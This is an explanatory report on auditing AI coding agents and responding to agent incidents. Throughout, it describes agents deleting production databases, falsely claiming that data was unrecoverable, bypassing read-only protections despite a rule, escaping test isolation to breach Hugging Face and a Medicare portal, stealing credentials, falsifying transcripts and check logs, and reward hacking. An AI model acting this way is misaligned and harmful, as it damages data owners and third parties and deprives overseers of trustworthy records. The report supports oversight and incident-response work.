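Zheng and colleagues ran each of three tasks three times with AgentSight and three times without it. AgentSight slowed the tasks by 2.9% on average, ranging from 0.4% for compiling a project to 4.9% for writing code. Bühler and colleagues made 12 comparisons, with ten runs on each side, and found no significant difference.

Both results are imprecise because agents take different amounts of time to do the same task. In eight of the 12 comparisons, the median time was lower with monitoring, which must be chance because monitoring cannot speed up an agent. Bühler and colleagues calculate that ten runs could detect only a large effect. The slowdown is probably too small to matter to most users, but neither study measures it well. Examining thousands of events per session may take more resources than recording them.

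### What current products capture and keep

GitLab, which hosts code and sells its own coding agents, is testing a dashboard that collects sessions from those agents and from Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The outside agents run on developers' own machines, so someone has to set up collection there. For Claude Code, the setup program installs hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain points in a session. Codex and Cursor need an extra option, which adds a background job that sends their sessions every 30 minutes. The dashboard will miss these agents' sessions on any machine where nobody has set up collection for them.

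GitLab's session records for its own agents show the developer's prompt, the tools the agent called, the outside tool servers it used, the model, and the project the agent changed. A customer can download a copy that nobody can alter, or send the events to a security monitoring system. A list of tool calls would still show the key-stealing script as one action, although GitLab describes this as a record of "every agent action".

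The dashboard gives totals for the past seven or 30 days, but GitLab's announcement does not state how long the company keeps the sessions themselves. A customer who may need the evidence a year later should probably export it now. The announcement also does not mention access to the model's reasoning.

Records on developers' machines can disappear within weeks. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) studied seven of their own projects, which used Claude Code between 11 September and the end of October. By 4 November, the date of their paper, they had transcripts of the main sessions for only three of the projects, and for one of those they had only the first part. One of the other four projects had run on another machine, and its transcripts were not available to them.

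An agent's reasoning is often unavailable, however long a customer keeps the log. Bühler and colleagues note that some model providers return it only in encrypted form, as in the Codex record described earlier. AgentSight's method would not help, because it removes the encryption that protects traffic in transit, not the encryption the provider applied to the reasoning.

### Fields that nobody recorded

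A record can also lack a detail that only later proves important. While collecting data on when a second company's review is needed, Xu and Chen found that their software accepted verdicts from reviewing programs that had crashed. The software had not stored the exit status of each attempt, a number that indicates whether the program finished normally, so they couldn't tell whether the fault had affected any of their data. They set aside all 25 completed observations and two pending ones, and started again with a version that records the exit status.

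*SaltBench* (2026), a project for comparing methods of software work, reports a similar gap. Its results did not record which software build produced them. The project could still match each result to a version of its tools, but calls this "a reconstruction after the fact and not a receipt". Its claim that two stages of the experiment used the same client program is based on a comparison of file sizes.

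Both teams published their raw evidence or kept it for later audit, and both still lacked a basic field.

### Comparing the files before and after

A simpler check doesn't depend on recording the agent's actions at all. Someone lists the files before the run, lists them again afterwards and looks for changes that the task did not call for. Abdo and Brom built this check into their workflow, in which each task declares the files it may change. The lists contain each file's path, size and time of last modification. If *C* is the set of files that differ from the first list, and D₁ to Dₖ are the files declared by the tasks carried out so far, the undeclared changes are

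U = C − (D₁ ∪ … ∪ Dₖ)

If U is not empty, the work should stop. If the task in the login test declares only the two source files, U would contain the weakened test, the dependency list and any package files installed in the project's folder, even if the diff omits them.

The agent in charge of the workflow flagged 11 of 247 checks. Six of these flags came from a program that synchronised files with cloud storage, and three from changes that the authors had requested or authorised during the work. Another came from a verification command that rebuilt files its task did not list. Only one came from an agent acting on its own initiative, when it ran a syntax check that left temporary files behind. Most of the flags therefore had nothing to do with misconduct, but somebody still had to investigate them.

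The comparison misses several kinds of change:

- **Changes outside the folder.** Agents in the study left scratch files and downloads elsewhere, which only their own reports revealed.
- **Further edits to a declared file.** The authors edited a book chapter online while a task was working on it, and the check did not notice.
- **Files that exist only briefly.** One agent created a cache folder and deleted it before the next check.
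- **Actions that leave the files alone.** These include reading a key, altering a database and sending a message.

Size and time are also weak evidence of a file's content, since a program can replace text with other text of the same length and reset the time. Comparing hashes of the files' contents would find such a change. It would also avoid some false alarms, such as one raised when the synchronising program had changed only the time.

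Who runs the comparison also matters. In this workflow, the agent in charge both ran the checks and recorded the results. Abdo and Brom found other undeclared changes that the agent had recorded as declared. Once, it logged that the work had to stop, then seconds later ran a script to change that entry to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the original entry survived. The saved file lists cover only whole rounds of work, so nobody can recompute the individual checks. Abdo and Brom designed the workflow and were its only users, and Claude Code helped analyse the results, so the counts are best treated as examples of what can go wrong.

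File lists and system-call rules can complement each other. The malicious Git remote that AgentSpy's rules missed is stored in a file in the project folder. A diff would not show the change because Git does not track its own settings, but a file list that included that file would. A reviewer would still have to open the file to see that the new address was malicious.

### How often agents do something nobody requested

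Lim and Neo tested how readily agents go beyond a request. They took 100 real Claude Code sessions from the SWE-chat collection, cut each one partway through and had a different agent continue it. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, played the user and supplied the results of the agent's tool calls for up to three exchanges, steering each continuation towards one of three situations. Testing three models this way produced 900 continuations, which DeepSeek V4 Flash then judged.

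| Situation | What counted | Runs in 100, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| The user only asks questions | Creating, editing or deleting a file | 6 to 31 |
| The user's login fails and a colleague's is in a nearby file | Using the colleague's login | 1 to 6 |
| The file to be changed is read-only | Removing or getting around the protection | 87 to 94 |

The rate for read-only files may be high because agents mistake the error for a fault they should repair. Lim and Neo therefore repeated these runs with a written project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. With the rule in place, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never got around the protection, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100 runs. In one of those runs, it acknowledged the rule and then reasoned that it had to "work around it".

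The researchers designed the situations to tempt the agents, so these rates don't apply to everyday use. The login figures may even be too low for the situation described, because some agents never ran a command that would have revealed the colleague's login. The figures for questions depend on what counts as a change. A person checked ten of those cases and disagreed on three, all because the person had not counted edits to comments or documents as changes. The tool results were also simulated, and no Claude model was tested, even though every session had begun with one. However, when a model compared the continuations with other real sessions, it judged the continuations more realistic 42% of the time, close to the 43% for the originals.

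Even a complete log may be easy to misread. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra could not edit a file and found that someone had set a flag to prevent changes. It removed the flag, described this as restoring write permission, and continued for about 60 messages without mentioning it again. A reader skimming the log might take the step for a routine repair. A list of paths, sizes and times would show that the file had changed, but not that the flag had been removed.

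Bühler and colleagues studied tasks that were not designed to tempt agents to misbehave. Among 88 combinations of task and model where all three runs passed every test, 16 (18.2%) had at least one run that included activity unrelated to the task. Eight of the 16 involved network services that the task did not call for, and in six the agent read the benchmark's own tests. The rate per run must be lower, and some of this activity was mild, such as a web search for a citation.

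More serious cases occur in real use. Bühler and colleagues cite an OpenAI disclosure about an agent that already had the correct data on its own machine. The agent uploaded the data to a public website without authorisation, just to get a web address that its browser tool could cite.

### Measuring what the records miss

To measure what every record misses, researchers would need a list of actions from a source other than the records. They could plant scripts with known effects in ordinary tasks on disposable machines. One script might start a second program and send data over an encrypted connection. Others might create and delete a file, write outside the project's folder, use another person's account or hand work to a program that was already running. They would keep all four kinds of record at once and also compare the file lists. For each planted action, they would note whether each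 record had an entry and whether the entry named the target and the data. They should also include harmless versions of the same actions to count false alarms.

The monitor's slowdown would be easier to measure by replaying the same commands with and without it, which removes the variation between an agent's runs. For commercial products, a customer could compare the sessions started on developers' machines with those that reached the dashboard, then request the same records again after a month, six months and a year. To estimate how often agents do things nobody asked for, researchers would have to record ordinary work without steering it and have people judge the actions from the combined record.

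## What an audit can still do once an action has taken effect

An audit of the login test starts too late to save the column or keep the key private, but the auditor can still look for ways to repair or limit the damage. Five incidents from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how much an auditor can do at that stage and how late the work often starts.

In two of the five cases, a coding agent deleted a customer's database during ordinary work. In the other three, AI companies were testing their own agents, and the agents broke into someone else's systems. The test cases are a poor guide to how often coding agents do harm, but they are useful here because information about them was disclosed and several organisations had to work out what happened.

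| Incident | Agent | Took effect | Found | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Coding agent at work | July 2025 | By 18 July 2025, when the user posted about it | Probably short; the exact time of the deletion is unclear |
| PocketOS | Coding agent at work | 24 April 2026 | By 25 April | About a day at most |
| Anthropic's tests | Agents under test | From April 2026 | Disclosed on 30 July | 91 to 120 days from the earliest breach to the disclosure |
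| Medicare portal | Agent under test | 18 June 2026 | 11 August | 54 days, then another 30 before OpenAI told the Australian government |
| Hugging Face | Agents under test | From 11 July 2026 | By Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | At most 5 days for the victim, 9 for OpenAI |

The owners of the deleted databases noticed quickly, as expected when an application loses its data. Copying a file doesn't break anything, so nobody has an immediate reason to look. The real delays are probably longer than those in the table, because it can include only incidents that somebody eventually found.

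### Two databases that coding agents deleted

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted his production database, which according to Fortune (2025) held data on more than 1,200 executives. The deletion happened during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change anything. The agent then told him that a rollback would not work.

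Replit's claim that it had destroyed all versions of the database was wrong. In a post from 18 July, reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin described the claim and then added that "the rollback did work". Fortune describes the recovery as manual, so the accounts differ on how he recovered the data but agree that he did. The Stack quotes Replit's documentation, which stated that a rollback included database changes.

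Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or did not know what recovery options existed. Nothing published shows which is true. An agent's admission of failure may generally be more reliable than its claim of success, but this agent correctly reported that it had deleted the data while wrongly claiming that the data was lost for good. An owner who believes such a claim may stop looking for the data or overwrite something recoverable. It is safer to ignore the agent's opinion and try restoring a backup into a separate database.

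Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company was separating development databases from production ones, improving rollback and adding a mode in which the agent only plans. NDTV reported that he also promised a refund and an investigation. The separation matters most because it would keep an agent that makes the same mistake away from the live data.

The second case ended similarly, though less neatly. PocketOS makes software for car-rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, found a credential mismatch in a test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the production database and its backups, and a single request deleted both in under ten seconds.

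Reports disagree about the recovery. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. SC Media reports that Railway restored the data within an hour, while TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* says the database was restored from a three-month-old backup. These could be different stages of one recovery. PocketOS may have run on the old backup until Railway recovered newer data, and the hour may be counted from when Railway started work. None of the reports establishes that order, so it is unclear whether PocketOS permanently lost any recent records.

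Railway told Live Science (*"I violated every principle I was given"*) that it had restored the data and that it keeps disaster backups as well as users' own backups. Before that, the affected company's founder, Jeremy Crane, had been rebuilding what he could from Stripe (a payment service), calendars and email. Other companies' records can replace only the lost data that those companies happened to need.

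The agent wrote a long confession, admitting that it had guessed and had run a destructive command nobody requested. The confession attracted most of the headlines but was of little use for repair. The findings about Railway were more useful. Its interface deleted volumes immediately, with no delay in which someone could cancel, and the company kept backups on the volume they were meant to protect. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane himself put more weight on these faults than on the model's decision. Railway has since added safeguards.

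In both cases the data was recovered because a usable copy had survived. The owners could have used a good log of the run to identify what to restore, but they would still have needed the copy.

### A small share of a large number

Most actions are much easier to undo than deleting a database. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which used a model to classify agents' tool calls, estimated that only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared to be irreversible.

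Across a million actions, that share comes to

1,000,000 × 0.008 = 8,000

A million actions is only about 17,000 sessions at the typical length in the SWE-chat collection, which is 59 actions. If the same share of actions were irreversible in coding sessions, there would be roughly one for every two sessions. Most would be actions the user wanted, such as sending an email. But if only one in a thousand of the irreversible actions was a mistake, the million actions would still include eight such mistakes.

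The 0.8% is a rough estimate, because a classifier can mislabel a call like the migration in the login test as routine, and because whether an action can be undone depends on the system it runs in. PocketOS, for example, lost its backups along with its data. The estimate does suggest that it would be practical for a team to have a person review every irreversible action beforehand, if those actions can be identified reliably.

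### Files opened on a government portal

In June 2026, OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicines in an internal test of its abilities. A statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, refused the agent some of the information. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, the agent got around the restriction on 18 June, opened public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server.

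OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August and told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. It sent the notice to a public mailbox for reports of security flaws. Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber-security agency, on 15 September, 89 days after the access. The government's own systems had not detected the access. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why.

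The known damage is limited. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent saw aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. OpenAI said its review "found no evidence of patient records being accessed". The reliability of that statement depends on the logs, but a better reason to believe it is that the portal does not hold individual records. The public accounts don't describe the files the agent wrote to the server, and someone has to identify and remove them before the system can count as restored.

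Anthropic's cases also came from tests. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The breaches dated back to April. One model had also published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems. Removing such a package prevents new installations but does not clean the machines that have already run it, so somebody has to find and inspect each one.

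### What investigators reconstructed at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test and meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from each other. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

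Three parties then examined the attack, each with a different part of the evidence.

Hugging Face had the record of what happened on its own systems. Its monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion, and the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. It had models read a log of more than 17,000 events to build a timeline and list the credentials involved, which took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack commands in the log, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

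*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later, fuller timeline from Hugging Face that covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The company recovered them from logs in a code sandbox that the agents had used, so the timeline doesn't include actions that left no trace there. Staff told Fortune (2026) that every destructive command to the company's cloud services had been a dry run, which reports what a command would do without doing it. Hugging Face therefore had to deal mainly with copied data and stolen credentials, and much less with lost data.

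Hugging Face could not tell from its own evidence whose agents these were. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate activity in its own research systems, and the next day it found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had stored. It asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible when it heard that the credentials had already been cancelled. Hugging Face had also seen OpenAI's server name and the same outside storage account in its own investigation, so the two companies together could identify the agents more firmly than either could alone.

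Outside investigators carried out the third examination. Two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

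Hugging Face had inferred that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. After reading the transcripts, METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI, which also reviewed the agents' reasoning, still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The logged actions are the same under either explanation, so judging the motive depends on how one interprets the agents' messages and reasoning, which are not always a reliable guide to why a model acted.

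METR's report acknowledges other weaknesses in its evidence. The data lacked a small part of the agents' activity. The material was still too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to review it. OpenAI set the dates under review and could remove non-public information, although METR states that nothing important to the conclusions was removed except where the report notes it. METR also did not check OpenAI's account of the incident.

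A more basic problem is that some of the transcripts were false. In about 7% of those METR evaluated, agents had in places made the transcript show a different command from the one that ran. All the cases METR found were small. OpenAI reports that it observed attempts to manipulate tool records, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different attempts or different logs. Both could also be true if the logs accurately stored the command the agent presented while something else ran. An auditor would then need a record from the operating system to find the difference.

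### What came back and what did not

| Incident | Restored or repaired | Permanent or unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | The database | The interruption |
| PocketOS | The database, although reports differ on how recent the restored data was | A 30-hour outage, and perhaps some records |
| Anthropic's tests | Not clear from the public account | The package's runs on 15 systems |
| Medicare portal | No damage to the data reported; the fate of the files the agent wrote is unclear | The agent's sight of non-public files |
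| Hugging Face | Rebuilt servers and replaced credentials | Copies of private code and data |

Hugging Face found "no evidence" of tampering with public models and datasets, but it made a stronger claim about its published packages and container images (ready-made bundles of software), which it reported as verified clean. If the company compared them with trusted versions, that result does not depend on a complete log of the attack. Where such a comparison is possible, an auditor should prefer it to searching the log for suspicious entries.

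### Why a disclosed secret has to be replaced

A leaked secret cannot be recovered the way a stolen object can, because whoever received it can keep a copy. If the analysis service in the login test deletes the uploaded log, one copy is gone, but nobody can prove that no other copy exists in a backup, another customer's search results or somebody's notes. Confirming the deletion is still useful, but it does not make the key safe.

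A key works only while a service accepts it, so its owner can make every copy useless by cancelling it. Owners can't do this with source code or medical histories, which remain informative for as long as somebody has them.

The Hugging Face incident shows what can happen when nobody cancels an exposed or stolen key. The agents found 14 user credentials that other people had exposed in a public dataset and that still worked. On 13 July they also stole a signing key from OpenAI's package server, which supplies software to its agents. Six days later, agents running a different model found material the earlier agents had left behind. The key still worked, and they used it to regain administrator access.

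Replacing the key is therefore urgent, but it is only the first step. The old key may have been used to create accounts or other keys, which can keep working after the old one is replaced. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had made. The owner also has to search the service's log for every use of the old key between the disclosure and the replacement. For the login test, the owner would check what anybody did with the access key after the upload. If the service kept no log, the owner would have to treat any data the key could reach as possibly exposed.

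This is where a late audit has its clearest value. The owners cannot replace a key if they don't know it leaked.

### Telling the people affected

An owner who has not been told cannot take any of these steps. Hugging Face published its notice while it was still assessing the damage. It advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts, and said it would contact affected parties directly. Some users probably replaced tokens that were never at risk, but that is a minor inconvenience.

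OpenAI said it spent the 30 days between finding the Medicare access and reporting it "validating and investigating the facts". Checking first has some value, since a false alarm wastes the recipient's time and a vague one is hard to act on. But the agency could have helped with the checking, because it had its own server logs, which OpenAI lacked. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI got in touch on the day it found the credentials, and the two companies confirmed the connection within hours.

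Delay also destroys evidence. If an owner hears about an incident after 84 days, short-lived records such as Claude Code's file snapshots may be gone. An early notice with the affected account, the time and the kind of access would at least let the owner preserve its logs while the investigation continues.

### Looking for other cases

After an incident, investigators have something specific to search for in older runs. OpenAI found the Medicare access while reviewing past activity for misaligned behaviour, three weeks after it had publicly disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. For its technical report, it also searched millions of training and testing runs. It found, for example, that agents had used exposed Hugging Face credentials in unrelated research on 26 May, almost seven weeks before the July attack. At the time, an internal team had noticed agents on the message board and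 some forbidden internet access, but nobody had recognised these as signs of a danger to other companies.

Outsiders can find cases that a company missed in its own search or has not disclosed. PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* reports that six groups of investigators found more than ten previously undisclosed websites that the agents had used to exchange messages during a test. The agents were not supposed to post anything on the web, although this was not hacking.

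One of the sites was a German wiki. According to Fortune, about half of the accounts involved had names that referred to OpenAI, and the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to the company. The researchers took this as a sign that OpenAI had found out and shut the agents down. That is plausible, but the timing of some visits is weak evidence of what anyone at OpenAI knew. The episode also shows that records held by the receiving service are useful, because people without access to OpenAI's logs could read the wiki's history.

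METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents, with permission to run the models and examine the training data. Researchers could then test why an agent acted as it did, which they cannot do with a log alone. Companies would also have to keep the old models and records, which would take up storage and reduce confidentiality.

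### Changing the next run

An audit that comes too late for one run may still help prevent problems in a later one. OpenAI had at least two chances to learn from auditing earlier runs before the Hugging Face attack.

On 27 June, 14 days before the breach, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the server had failed, a second investigation found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, removed a shared credential and blocked the paths the agents had used. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and within about a day agents had reached the internet again by a different route.

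Both investigations found important facts, but the people responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board, and the repairs dealt with one route rather than the agents' persistent efforts to find a route. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The response on 19 July was also slow compared with the agents. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. Agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's own store at 14:43, and OpenAI began stopping the test runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI has since adopted a rule for severe alerts from the monitors that read its agents' reasoning and actions. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under a similar rule, the runs would have stopped about two hours before the agents read the secrets, assuming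 the right people had answered.

OpenAI also reports that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because the company improved its search for this behaviour after learning what to look for. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitor's designers had not seen, and would also count false alarms.

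Companies that train models have a further reason to inspect old runs. OpenAI found training tasks in which an agent had cheated and received a reward for it. In one, the agent broke into the place where the reference program was stored and copied the answer. Rewarding a behaviour makes it more likely in future, so a missed violation in training can influence many later runs. An audit can't take back a reward the model has already learned from, but it can help the company find and remove the faulty task before training the next model.

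A team that only uses coding agents has simpler remedies. After the login test, it could remove the live database's password from the agent's machine, block the migration script from running outside a test copy, and strip keys from error logs as they are written. Otherwise, the next agent given a similar request will have access to the same script and password. After making these changes, the team should repeat the original request in an isolated environment to check that they work.
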